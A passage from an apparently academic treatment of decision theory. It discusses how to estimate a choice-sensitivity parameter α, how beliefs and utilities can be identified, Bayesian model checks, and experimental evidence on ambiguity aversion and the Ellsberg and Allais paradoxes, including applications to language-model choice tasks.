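If we double every utility and halve α, the product α × V stays the same, and so does every choice probability. Expected utilities of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.6 with α = 2.5 give the same 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06 as before. Choices therefore can't determine α until the assessor fixes the scale. On Helzner's scale from 0 to 1, α is the log-odds of choosing the best consequence over the worst when both are certain, so at α = 5 the odds are about 148 to 1.

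The estimate then depends on which consequences are on the list. Suppose an agent whose utility is proportional to money has α = 6 in a task with prizes from $0 to $3, so each extra dollar of expected value adds 2 to the log-odds. If the assessor adds a few problems with a $6 prize, one unit of utility is worth $6 instead of $3. The agent's α doubles to 12, even though it chooses as before on the old problems.

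Comparing two agents on the same task avoids this problem, but α still depends on how much each agent cares about the stakes. Someone who barely cares about winning $3 may choose carelessly and get a low α, but choose carefully when the prize is $3,000. A low α from the $3 task alone could therefore reflect either lack of interest or poor judgment.

### Problems with a narrow range of prizes

In a paper published in final form in 2011, Wilcox objected to using one precision parameter (his equivalent of α) for problems with different ranges of prizes. One of his examples is a choice between £100 for certain and an even chance of £50 or £150, in an experiment with prizes from £0 to £150. A more risk-averse agent should be more likely to take the certain £100.

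Let one agent's utility be the square root of the prize, and let a more risk-averse agent's utility be the tenth root. If we scale both so that £0 is worth 0 and £150 is worth 1, and set α = 50 for both, we get:

| Utility function | £100 for certain | Gamble | Gap | Probability of taking the £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.816 | 0.789 | 0.028 | 0.80 |
| Tenth root | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.012 | 0.65 |

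The more risk-averse agent takes the safe option less often. Its utility rises so steeply between £0 and £50 that differences above £50 are tiny by comparison, even though nobody can win less than £50 in this problem.

Wilcox's solution, contextual utility, divides each gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in that problem. The gaps become 0.066 and 0.118, so the more risk-averse agent is again more likely to take the £100. He borrows the idea from research on perception, in which people confused the same musical tones more often when they heard them within a wider range. In Orme and Hey's data, contextual utility explained people's choices as well as or better than the other noise models he tried.

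Helzner replies that all the problems in one of his tasks draw on the same list of consequences, so his scale and Wilcox's coincide. But Wilcox's problems also share a list. For the scales to coincide, each problem must also be able to produce both the best and the worst consequence on the list. That condition is plausible for the insurance task, where neither, one or both investigators might agree about any claim, but less safe for the urn task. The urn task's payouts of $0, $1, $2 and $3 have the same proportions as Wilcox's prizes, so a choice between a certain $2 and an even chance of $1 or $3 would give the same numbers as in the table. A designer can avoid the problem by making both extremes possible on every menu.

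### When caution looks like noise

In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2015; final version 2018), Apesteguia and Ballester show that the difficulty extends well beyond Wilcox's examples. They consider a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The utility of m dollars is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion. Anyone with ω above 0.19 prefers the $5.

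With a precision of 1, the probability of choosing the gamble falls to about 22% at ω = 0.75, then rises to 33% at ω = 2 and 44% at ω = 5. As ω grows, this formula brings the utilities of all the prizes closer together, so even a strong preference produces only a small difference in expected utility. An agent with ω = 2 and one with ω = 0.32 would both take the gamble about a third of the time, so an observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell them apart.

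The same squeezing affects estimates of precision. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalyzed 7,928 choices between gambles by 253 Danish adults. They estimated a precision of 0.275 for the whole group and 128.8 for the most risk-averse fifth. The second figure is very uncertain, but the estimate rose at every step as they narrowed the sample to more risk-averse people. The estimate of ω also rose, from 0.66 to 1.47, which makes a 1% change in a prize of 2,000 kroner about 450 times smaller in units of utility. That is enough to explain nearly all of the increase in precision, so the increase doesn't show that cautious people are hundreds of times more rational.

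Helzner's scale prevents this kind of shrinkage because it keeps the best and worst consequences one unit apart. It removes the objection completely when there are three consequences, as in the insurance task, because only the middle utility is free, and raising it always favors the safer option, which has the higher chance of the middle consequence. With four consequences, the reversal can return, as the choice between a certain $2 and the $1-or-$3 gamble shows. Helzner also replies that he compares values of α only within one task design. That protects his comparisons from changes of scale between tasks, but it doesn't correct estimates of how risk-averse an agent is.

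Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the noise in the agent's tastes. In their random parameter model, the agent draws a slightly different level of risk aversion for each choice and then maximizes expected utility exactly. Greater risk aversion then always makes the agent less likely to choose the riskier option. In the Danish data, the model's precision stayed between 2.5 and 2.9 in every group. But this precision measures how stable the agent's tastes are. It can't replace α as a measure of how closely an agent follows SEU, because every choice in the model maximizes expected utility for some taste, apart from any trembles the assessor adds.

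Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, argue that the danger arises only under restrictive assumptions. If the assessor estimates precision together with risk aversion, a change of scale that affects every problem equally changes only the estimated precision. Estimates can be distorted when groups of problems on different scales share one precision parameter, but in their simulations, letting the precision vary in a simple way made them stable again. This result supports Helzner's practice of estimating a separate α for each task.

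### Alpha or an exact index

For a short record, an exact test is usually better. Two definite preferences about Ellsberg's urn are enough to refute SEU without any assumption about errors, but they provide almost no information about α. Estimating α takes many choices even when the assessor knows the expected utilities. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the 95% interval around an estimate of 5 runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 after 100 choices. It would run from roughly 0.4 to 9 after 25 choices and from 3.9 to 6.1 after 400. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, so doubling that number should cut the error by about 29%, close to the 27% that Helzner found in simulations.

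When the record of choices is long, α is a better measure than the CCEI and other indices based on the worst contradiction. Those indices can only stay the same or get worse as the assessor adds choices, so an agent with a steady rate of small errors looks less consistent the longer the test lasts. Estimates of α don't tend to worsen with the length of the test. An assessor who uses the worst-contradiction indices should give every agent the same problems.

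α also handles repeated problems better than GARP, because its estimate reflects how often the agent switches and how close the options were. GARP can miss switching entirely. If an agent buys two different portfolios on the same budget line, both cost the same, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and GARP is not violated. But counting identical answers at temperature 0 as independent choices would make the interval around α far too narrow.

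Softmax suits menus, where the assessor can list every option. Using it on a budget line requires either a list of permitted portfolios or a further assumption about how errors spread along the line, so the exact indices are the simpler starting point for budget choices.

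## Separating sensitivity from beliefs and utilities, and checking the estimate

The assessor has to infer α, beliefs and utilities from the same choices, so the three can be hard to tell apart. From the choices, the assessor can learn only α times the differences in expected utility, and each expected utility is itself a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities. Very different combinations of beliefs, utilities and sensitivity can therefore predict the same choices.

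### Different beliefs and utilities, same choices

Take an insurance task like Helzner's, in which neither, one or both investigators agree about a forwarded claim. "Neither" has utility 0 and "both" has utility 1. Ann gives "one" a utility of 0.5, while Ben gives it 0.8. They also hold different beliefs about three claims:

| Claim | Ann's probabilities (neither, one, both) | Ann's expected utility | Ben's probabilities (neither, one, both) | Ben's expected utility |
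|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.4 |

If Ann and Ben have the same α, they choose each claim with the same probability from every menu, so no number of these choices would let an observer tell Ann from Ben.

Differences in beliefs can hide differences in sensitivity in the same way. Cara has Ann's utilities but sees less difference between the claims, so her expected utilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the gaps between them are half as large as Ann's. If Ann's α is 5 and Cara's is 10, multiplying each agent's α by her gaps gives the same results, so the two choose alike. Putting utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because it fixes the utilities of the best and worst consequences but not the gaps between the options' expected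 utilities, which also depend on the agent's beliefs.

### When a prize is worth more in some states

A related problem affects Savage's theorem, even though it assumes a complete set of preferences. The theorem's probabilities are unique only if each consequence has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Let p be the agent's probabilities according to the theorem, and let q be any other probabilities that give every state some chance. Then for each state s and consequence x,

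p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u(x)].

The term in square brackets is a new utility that depends on the state. Beliefs q and this new utility give every option the same expected utility as before, so they explain the agent's preferences equally well.

Baccelli illustrates this with an exchange-rate example from a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a trader expects a dollar to buy one euro if a treaty passes and half a euro if it fails. The trader is indifferent between winning any small sum in dollars if the treaty passes and winning the same sum if it fails. An observer who thinks in dollars concludes that the trader gives the treaty a 1/2 probability of passing.

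But a euro will be worth $1 if the treaty passes and $2 if it fails, so the trader is indifferent between €1 on failure and €2 on passage. An observer who thinks in euros concludes that the trader considers failure twice as likely as passage, which puts the probability of passage at 1/3. Both observers have read the trader's choices correctly, but they disagree about which currency has a constant value to the trader, and the bets can't settle that. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independent utility a convention that the axioms don't imply.

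Economists have looked for extra evidence that would identify an agent's subjective probabilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences the agent would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities, and require its actual preferences to be consistent with them. But *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probabilities. The paper develops another system of axioms that does guarantee one.

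Baccelli argues that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs if the agent can influence which state occurs, or if it departs from expected utility in certain ways, for example by judging each option by the worst of several probability distributions. Both results assume that if utility depends on the state, it does so in the same way for every option. Even under this assumption, choices cannot reveal the beliefs of an agent that follows expected utility perfectly.

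Switching from p to q leaves every expected utility unchanged, so it leaves α unchanged too. Problems arise when an assessor reports what the agent believes, or when the fitted model rules out state-dependent utilities that the agent has. An agent that cares more about investigators agreeing on a large claim than on a small one may appear to think agreement on large claims is more likely.

### Helzner's model

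Helzner limits the possible beliefs by tying them to features, a list of numbers that describes each option. His model works in four steps:

1. It multiplies an option's features by a table of weights, β, to give each consequence a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. Scores of 0, 1 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42.
2. It divides the utility scale from 0 to 1 into steps between neighboring consequences, δ, which can't be negative and add up to 1.
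3. It calculates the option's expected utility, η. With a middle utility of 0.5, the example gives about 0.63.
4. It applies the softmax choice rule to the expected utilities, with sensitivity α.

The model also needs priors for the unknown quantities. In Helzner's basic version, the prior for α is lognormal, with a median of 1 and 90% of its weight between about 0.2 and 5.2. Each belief weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every way of dividing the utility scale into steps is equally likely. Fitting the model to a record of choices turns these priors into a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is given those choices.

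### What unlimited data would settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it exactly. Helzner proves that α is identifiable given the expected utilities, as long as some menu contains two options, r and s, whose expected utilities differ. In that case

α = ln(P(r)/P(s)) ÷ (η(r) − η(s)).

This proof does not help with Ann and Cara, because the assessor doesn't know their expected utilities. Helzner acknowledges this limit. He recovers α well when beliefs and utilities are unknown, but he presents this as a finding about his priors and designs, not as a consequence of the proof.

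Sensitivity is easier to estimate from lotteries with known probabilities, because the agent's beliefs don't affect the expected utilities. Suppose the assessor offers a choice between a 75% and a 25% chance of the best consequence, with the worst consequence otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.75 and 0.25 for everybody. Ann and Ben, with α = 5, take the better lottery 92% of the time, while Cara, with α = 10, takes it more than 99% of the time, so the assessor can now tell Cara from Ann.

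The assessor can tell Ann from Ben by offering each a choice between the middle consequence for certain and the 75% lottery. Ann's log-odds of taking the certain option are 5 × (0.5 − 0.75) = −1.25, so she takes it 22% of the time. Ben's are 5 × (0.8 − 0.75) = 0.25, so he takes it 56% of the time.

Helzner proves the general result. With K consequences, the design needs at least K lotteries whose probabilities, including those of the middle consequences, vary in enough different directions, and it needs menus that link these lotteries. The method also assumes that the agent is equally sensitive whether it knows the probabilities or has to supply them.

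Economists have used a similar strategy with people. The later version of *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* uses an experiment with real money to estimate subjective probabilities and attitudes to risk together.

Beliefs are harder to determine, even when α and the utilities are known. Each option has one expected utility, and choices reveal only differences between options, so 15 options provide at most 14 independent facts. In Helzner's basic design, with three consequences and five features, the model has (3 − 1) × 5 = 10 free belief weights. (One consequence's weights don't count, because adding the same amount to every score changes no probability.)

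Fourteen facts may not be enough to determine 10 unknowns, since some facts might duplicate others. Helzner therefore calculates the rank of the relevant matrix, which is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can affect the differences between options. The rank was 10 at all 20 sets of weights he tried, so unlimited data could at least distinguish the true weights from others close to them. His insurance task for language models has 30 claims and 32 features, which gives 64 free weights but at most 29 facts, and asking about the same 30 claims more often can't raise that limit.

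### What 50 choices settle

Helzner's comparison of 25 and 50 choices comes from 100 simulations of his basic design, which also show how much a realistic amount of data reveals about utilities. In each one, he drew a true α, beliefs and utilities from the priors and used them to generate choices. He then fitted the model to different selections of those choices: 25 with unknown probabilities, 50 with unknown probabilities, or 25 of each kind. Because all the selections in a run came from the same simulated agent, differences between their estimates are due to the choices used rather than to differences between agents.

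| Change in the data | Effect on α | Effect on utilities |
|---|---|---|
| From 25 to 50 choices with unknown probabilities | Error fell by 27.1% (90% interval: 15.0% to 38.5%) | Not part of this comparison |
| Replacing 25 of the 50 with known-probability lotteries | Error rose by 8.1% (90% interval: a 22.0% rise to a 6.8% fall) | Intervals narrowed by about 0.8%, and error did not detectably change |

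The lotteries make the utilities identifiable, but they hardly improved the estimates. Identifiability means that unlimited data would determine the utilities, and 25 lottery choices can be far too few for it to help.

The question that separated Ann from Ben shows why. At α = 5, they took the certain option 22% and 56% of the time. At α = 1, the median of Helzner's prior in these simulations, the figures would be 44% and 51%. Asking each of them the question 25 times would give each figure a standard error of about 10 percentage points, more than the gap between the two figures. At α = 20, the figures would be under 1% and 73%, and a few answers would usually be enough to tell Ann from Ben.

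Known-probability lotteries may help more with sensitive agents than this study suggests, because Helzner did not choose his lotteries to be especially informative about utilities, and his interval for α does not rule out a modest benefit. Assessors should rerun the simulation with the problems they plan to use and a plausible range of α before deciding how many lotteries to include.

### Checking the prior

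Before collecting any choices, the assessor should work out what the prior implies about behavior by drawing many simulated agents from it, having them choose from the planned menus, and counting how often they pick the option with the highest expected utility.

This check led Helzner to change his prior for the insurance task. With a typical gap in expected utility of about 0.19, an agent with α = 1 would pick the better of two claims only 55% of the time, so under the basic prior almost every agent would choose nearly at random. He tried 12 alternatives and settled on one with a median α of about 20, under which simulated agents make the best choice about 78% of the time.

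Helzner says he posited this target and did not derive it. The check shows what an assumption means in practice, but not whether it suits the agent. An average of 78% can come from a population of similar agents or from a mixture of nearly perfect and nearly random ones, so it helps to look at the whole distribution.

### Recovering known values

The assessor next simulates choices from agents whose α is known, fits the model and compares the estimates with the true values. Helzner did this 50 times with the basic design. His 90% intervals for α contained the true value in 45 of the 50 runs, which is the expected 90%. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and the errors in the two were correlated.

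Estimates can be systematically wrong even when their average error is small. Helzner's estimates were too low for agents with a very high α and too high for those with a very low one, because the prior pulls estimates towards its center. This makes very different agents look more alike when their estimates are compared.

Helzner used only 20 runs for each of his language-model designs. If the intervals cover the right value 90% of the time, the share of 20 runs in which they do so has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the check would catch a large fault but could miss a moderate one. However many runs are used, the check cannot reveal that real agents choose by some other rule, because the simulated agents follow the model by construction.

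### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration is a more thorough test of the fitting program. The assessor draws a true value from the prior, simulates choices from it, fits the model and records where the true value ranks among random draws from the posterior. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. If the true values land at the extremes too often, the program is overconfident. Helzner ran 999 repetitions, and the program passed for α, the beliefs and the utilities.

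A program that ignores the choices and returns the prior can also pass this check. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that this happens if the assessor ranks only the parameters, because the true value and the program's draws then both come from the prior, so every rank is equally likely. They recommend also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the probability of the simulated choices under each set of parameter values. The true values usually make those choices more probable than draws from the prior do, so this ranking would expose the faulty program.

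Helzner ranked only the individual parameters. This is not a serious problem for α, because a program that ignored the data could not have recovered α so well. The ranks are less reassuring for beliefs and utilities, because their posteriors barely differed from their priors.

Testing one parameter at a time also can't reveal that beliefs and utilities remain unresolved. A posterior can be correctly calibrated and still leave open whether an agent resembles Ann or Ben, just as a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Ranking the parameters jointly would catch some further errors in the program, but as Helzner points out, no test based on ranks measures how much we have learned from the data.

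To check how much the choices reveal about α, the assessor can compare the width of the posterior with the width of the prior. In Helzner's 20 fits to language-model choices, the standard deviation of log α fell from 0.75 in the prior to between 0.21 and 0.29 in the posterior, so the choices provided a good deal of information about α. To see whether beliefs and utilities trade off against each other, the assessor has to plot them together.

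### Comparing the fitted model with the real choices

All the checks so far use simulated agents. A posterior predictive check uses the real record. The assessor simulates new choices from the fitted model and asks whether they resemble the agent's actual choices on some chosen summary. Helzner used three summaries:

- the overall probability that the model gave to the choices
- how often the agent picked the option the model considered most likely
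- the average probability the model gave to the chosen option

For each summary, he calculated the share of simulated records that scored at least as high as the real one. A share near 0 or 1 would indicate a poor fit, and the shares ranged from 0.32 to 0.66.

These summaries all measure how predictable the choices are overall, so a model could pass while missing a specific pattern. An assessor who suspects careless slips should compare the predicted and actual error rates on problems with large gaps, where softmax predicts almost no mistakes. An assessor who suspects ambiguity aversion should compare how often the agent chooses bets with known probabilities with how often the model predicts it will. If the study includes both kinds of problem, the same approach can test whether one α fits both, a check that Helzner recommends but did not perform.

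### Changing the prior

Finally, the assessor should refit the model with different priors and check whether the conclusions change. Helzner raised and lowered the median of his prior for α by a factor of about 1.65, and separately made the prior much wider. The sizes of the effects changed somewhat, most under the wider prior, but none of his qualitative conclusions changed.

He varied only the prior for α, but the prior for the belief weights should be varied too. With 32 features for 30 claims, his model can give the claims any pattern of beliefs, including Ann's and Cara's. We then can't tell from the choices alone whether the agent sees large differences between claims and has a low α, or sees small differences and has a high α. The belief prior therefore influences the estimate of α, because it makes some sizes of difference more plausible than others. If halving the standard deviation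 of the belief weights nearly doubles α, the reported estimate depends heavily on that prior. Comparisons between agents may still be valid if the change affects all their estimates alike.

### What a low alpha may mean

The simplest explanation for a low α is that the agent has stable beliefs and utilities but noise often keeps it from choosing the option they favor. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same problem can also get a low α if it follows a rule other than expected utility maximization.

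Suppose an agent always chooses bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III from Ellsberg's urn, and would pay a little to do so. Whatever probability it assigns to black, the amount by which bet I beats bet II is exactly the amount by which bet IV loses to bet III. Any belief that makes one choice more likely under the softmax model therefore makes the other less likely by the same amount. The model fits best when it gives both choices a probability of 1/2, so the agent appears to choose at random even though its choices never vary.

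The same agent can also get a high α. Helzner's model attaches beliefs to each option separately and links them only through the features. If the features allow it, the model can give bet II a 0.2 chance of winning and bet III a 0.5 chance. Bets I and IV, with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, are then clearly better, and the agent appears to maximize expected utility very reliably. But if black has a probability of 0.2, "red or yellow" must have a probability of 0.8, not 0.5. Helzner acknowledges that the model can represent ambiguity aversion as pessimistic beliefs in this way. A high α therefore doesn't show that the agent has one coherent set of probabilities for the colors. To test that, the assessor needs either a model that calculates every bet's chance of winning from the same color probabilities or an exact test.

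Assuming the wrong decision rule can also distort estimates of beliefs. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) inferred people's probabilities from their choices, once assuming expected utility and once assuming rank-dependent utility, in which the weight on a consequence depends on both its probability and how good it is compared with the other possible consequences. The two assumptions led to significantly different probabilities.

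A low α can also come from a poor model of beliefs. Suppose two claims have identical features in the model, but the agent has read in the files that one claimant has a history of fraud. The model gives both claims the same expected utility, so it predicts an even split. If the agent forwards the suspicious claim every time, the model treats a sensible, consistent policy as chance. The assessor can add the missing feature and refit, but extra features also make it easier to fit noise, so it is better to test the new model on choices held back from the fit.

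## Finding which requirement fails and whether the failure is a fault

An agent can depart from subjective expected utility in several ways. Its choices may be so inconsistent that no preferences could explain them, or it may have consistent preferences but avoid bets with unknown odds. A single score, such as α or a distance from SARSEU, doesn't distinguish between these departures. The distinction matters because only some departures have serious defenders.

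### Adding one requirement at a time

Dembo and colleagues locate the failure by scoring each person's purchases four times. Each score is a share of the budget, like the CCEI, and each test permits fewer utility functions than the one before:

1. Any increasing utility function is allowed, so the score is the CCEI itself.
2. The utility function must also respect better odds, judged only by the probabilities the experimenter announced. One portfolio has better odds than another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and for some amount more likely.
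3. The utility function must respect better odds under one full set of probabilities.
4. The utility function must have the expected utility form, with those same probabilities.

Economists call an agent's set of probabilities a prior. The second test allows for several priors, and the third allows only one.

In the experiment, only state 2 had a known probability, which was 1/3. Ten tokens in each of states 1 and 3 and five in state 2 therefore have better odds than five in each of states 1 and 3 and ten in state 2, however the remaining 2/3 is divided between states 1 and 3. Dembo and colleagues also assume that swapping the amounts in states 1 and 3 makes no difference, because nothing in the experiment suggested that either state was more likely. For the third and fourth tests, they give every state a probability of 1/3.

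The earlier pair of purchases that passed GARP but not SEU shows how the scores work. The agent bought (2, 3, 1) at prices (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1), spending 11 tokens each time. The any-utility score is 1 because the purchases satisfy GARP. The several-priors score is also 1, because both purchases are optimal for an agent that weights the smaller of its two uncertain payoffs by 1/2, the larger by 1/6, and the payoff in state 2 by 1/3.

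If all three states are equally likely, though, (3, 2, 1) is exactly as good as (2, 3, 1) and costs only 10 tokens at the first prices. The one-prior score is therefore 10/11, or about 0.91. The expected utility score is also 10/11, so the last requirement doesn't lower the score further. The whole failure comes from requiring a single prior, which we couldn't have learned from the final score alone.

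Three participants in the experiment show how differently real people can fail:

| Participant | Any utility function | Several priors | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 921 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| 340 | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.660 |
| 612 | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.750 |

Participant 921 spent about the same amount on each security, as someone with logarithmic utility would, and came close to passing every test. Participant 340 almost always bought equal amounts for the two uncertain states, so the unknown proportion could not affect the payoff. Their score barely falls until the test requires a single prior. Participant 612's score falls a little at every stage, and even several priors cannot explain some of those drops.

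### What people do when some odds are unknown

Of the 154 participants, 20 (13.0%) passed the any-utility test exactly. One passed with several priors, and nobody passed with one prior or with expected utility. The shares who came close are more informative:

| Score above | Several priors | One prior | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 83.1% | 66.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.90 | 68.2% | 44.8% | 28.6% |
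| 0.95 | 38.3% | 22.1% | 14.3% |

At the 0.90 threshold, more than half of the people who satisfied the several-priors requirement failed expected utility.

A looser requirement can never lower a score, so some of this gap could come from the added flexibility alone. Dembo and colleagues checked this by simulating random choosers with the same one-prior scores as the real participants. Allowing several priors helped the real participants more than the simulated ones, which suggests that many of them were avoiding unknown odds. The assumption of equal probabilities doesn't explain the gap either, because it gave close to the best fit among the single priors the researchers tried.

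They also tested a specific model of ambiguity aversion. It gives the worse of the two uncertain payoffs a share w of their combined weight and the better one the rest. The model is equivalent to expected utility with equal probabilities when w is 1/2, and it ignores the better payoff when w is 1. The best-fitting w was typically just above 1/2, and below 0.65 for nearly everyone. The model explained the choices of 66 people better than the one-prior requirement did and those of 69 people worse, with 19 ties, so no single alternative to SEU describes the whole group.

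### What people do when all the odds are known

The results were quite different in the team's companion experiment, in which 168 people knew that all three states were equally likely. With known odds there is only one prior, so three scores remain. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16.1% passed the any-utility test exactly and nobody passed either of the stricter tests. The expected utility scores were statistically indistinguishable from those under uncertainty, but the failures had a different source.

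On average, people lost 0.125 by the time the test required them to respect better odds, and only another 0.023 when it required expected utility. The first loss was larger for 85.1% of them. Nearly all theories that drop the sure-thing principle to explain Allais's gambles still require people to respect better odds, so for a typical person they could recover at most the second loss.

Failing to respect better odds is also much harder to defend. It can mean paying 5 tokens for the same chances available for 4, as in the earlier example with two equally likely states, and no attitude to risk justifies the extra token.

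Comparing the two losses can miss violations because each score depends on the worst contradiction in the record. If someone's careless choices have already lowered the score to 0.80, an Allais-type inconsistency that alone would lower it only to 0.90 may not show up. For 65 of the 168 people, adding the expected utility requirement did not lower the score, but we can't conclude that all of them respected the sure-thing principle. The people who made few careless choices provide a partial answer. Dembo and colleagues rescored random halves of each person's record and looked at the people who averaged above 0.95 for respecting better odds. The first loss was significantly larger than the second for 65.5% of them, a smaller majority than in the whole group.

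The number of securities also matters. The researchers simulated people who chose at random except that they always respected better odds. With two securities, more than 80% of these simulated people had expected utility scores above 0.9, compared with just over 20% with three. A study with two securities can therefore easily make people who merely respect better odds look like expected utility maximizers.

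### Why other studies found less room for caution

In two studies, Echenique, Imai and Saito found that people's choices rarely fit expected utility exactly. In the three surveys they analyzed with known odds, only five of 3,724 people fit it exactly. The CCEI tests only whether choices fit some utility function, so it can miss many departures from expected utility. Many people with a perfect CCEI still bought more of the expensive security when both states were equally likely.

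Participants in Echenique, Imai and Saito's market study were not told the probabilities. Among 501 members of an online panel, 44% satisfied GARP and 1.8% satisfied SEU. The researchers also tested maxmin expected utility (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989), in which the agent has several priors and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. One more person passed this test than passed SEU, for a pass rate of 2.0%.

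Differences between the tests may explain the apparent conflict with Dembo and colleagues' finding that several priors explain a lot. The several-priors class is much broader than maxmin and includes people who seek out unknown odds. The market study assumed risk aversion and counted exact passes, although maxmin also did little to reduce its measure of distance. Its participants had no security with known odds to choose, whereas state 2 provided one in the other experiment. Together, the results suggest that many people tend to avoid unknown odds when they can, but few plan strictly for the worst case.

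The market study also used Savage's small bonus. Its 127 laboratory participants could bet on a bag with ten chips of each of two colors or on a bag with an unknown mix. About 69% chose the known bag when the prizes were equal, and 44% still chose it when the unknown bag paid 50 cents more. An assessor who offered only equal prizes would have classed many nearly indifferent people as firmly ambiguity averse.

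### Is it a mistake to avoid unknown odds?

The case against the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn rests on the sure-thing principle:

1. Within each pair of bets, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow.
2. Only one ball comes out, so the payment on yellow never arrives together with a payment on red or black, and cannot make either of those payments better or worse.
3. The payment on yellow is therefore no reason to favor one bet over the other, and anyone who prefers red to black in the first pair should prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

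Savage supported the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. If he would buy knowing the Republican will win, and would also buy knowing the Democrat will win, he should buy without waiting for the result.

Defenders of the usual choices accept the first two steps and reject the third. The payment on yellow changes what the chooser knows about the chance of winning, even though it doesn't change what a black ball is worth. The chance of black is unknown, while the chance of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3. If it is reasonable to care about knowing the odds, it is reasonable to let the payment on yellow affect the choice.

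The positive case for caution also has three steps:

1. The chooser knows only that the urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls.
2. That information doesn't support any one probability of black, so an honest belief is a range from 0 to 2/3.
3. When beliefs are a range, it is reasonable to judge a bet by how it does at the unfavorable end.

The lowest possible chances of winning are 1/3 for bet I, 0 for bet II, 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV, so a cautious chooser takes I over II and IV over III.

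A critic of the second step can argue from symmetry that the chooser has no more reason to expect black than yellow, and so should give each a probability of 1/3. The usual choices are then permissible because the options are tied, but paying even a cent to make them is not. The defender can answer that a probability of 1/3 based on ignorance is different from one based on counting the balls, and that SEU cannot express the difference. I find it hard to see a decisive reply to this, but it shows only that SEU leaves something out, not that what it leaves out should affect choice.

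The third step is weaker. An agent that considered the full range and looked only at the worst case would take a guaranteed $1 over a bet that pays $100 on black, which is absurdly cautious. The defender can narrow the range or give the worst case only some extra weight, as most of the people in the experiment seem to have done. But then someone has to say how much extra weight is reasonable.

Caution can also make an agent distrust its own later choices. Suppose someone draws the ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the chooser wins $100. If not, the chooser must bet on red or black for $100. Beforehand, the cautious plan is to bet on black, because that makes the whole plan equivalent to bet IV, which wins with a known chance of 2/3. But once the chooser hears "not yellow", the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so red now has the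 better worst case. Switching to red turns the whole plan into bet III, which guarantees only a 1/3 chance. A chooser who foresees this would pay to remove the later choice, which an SEU maximizer would never do.

One reply is that a sensible agent makes a plan and sticks to it. This avoids the loss, but even after learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent must let its bet depend on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. The original disagreement about the sure-thing principle was over whether this kind of dependence is rational.

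One experiment casts doubt on whether the usual choices come from reasonable caution. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) offered 27 people a $10 bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls in 100, or on either green or yellow, whichever they chose, from an urn with an unknown mix of those two colors. Participants said in advance how they would bet after each possible result of two draws from the unknown urn, with each ball put back after it was drawn. Thirteen chose to bet on the drawn color if both balls matched and on white if they differed.

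That plan is worse than another one whatever the mix. "Green then yellow" and "yellow then green" are always equally likely, so someone who bets on green after one of them and on yellow after the other wins half of those bets on average, compared with 49% for betting on white. Of the 27 people, 18 chose plans that another plan beat in this way. Like SEU, standard models of ambiguity aversion rule out such plans.

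The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 46% to 83%. The task is also harder than Ellsberg's, so some people may have missed the better plan. But of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have bet on white with no draws, so the same impulse probably influenced their choices in both tasks. Caution about unknown odds may still be reasonable, but these results show that an assessor shouldn't assume a person who makes Ellsberg's choices is following a careful policy. A problem in which the cautious-looking choice is dominated can help distinguish such a policy from an impulse.

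### Options that cannot be compared

SEU also requires that the agent can rank any two options. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected this requirement. As Helzner explains, Levi allowed both probabilities and utilities to be indeterminate, so two options can both be permissible without being equally good.

In Allais's gambles, an agent might value $0 at 0 and $2,500,000 at 1 but not have settled whether $500,000 is worth 0.85 or 0.95. Gambles 2 and 4 have the higher expected utility in their pairs if it is worth 0.85, and gambles 1 and 3 do if it is worth 0.95. The agent may choose 1 and then 4, because each is the best in its pair on one of the two valuations. On Levi's analysis, this doesn't violate the principle that shared consequences are irrelevant, because the agent's choices don't express a ranking.

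An agent with a range of valuations can still make mistakes, as long as the range is limited. Both valuations rank a guaranteed $500,000 above an even chance of $2,500,000 or nothing, so an agent with this range would be making a mistake if it took the gamble. But an assessor who widens the range until it fits the agent's choices will never find a mistake.

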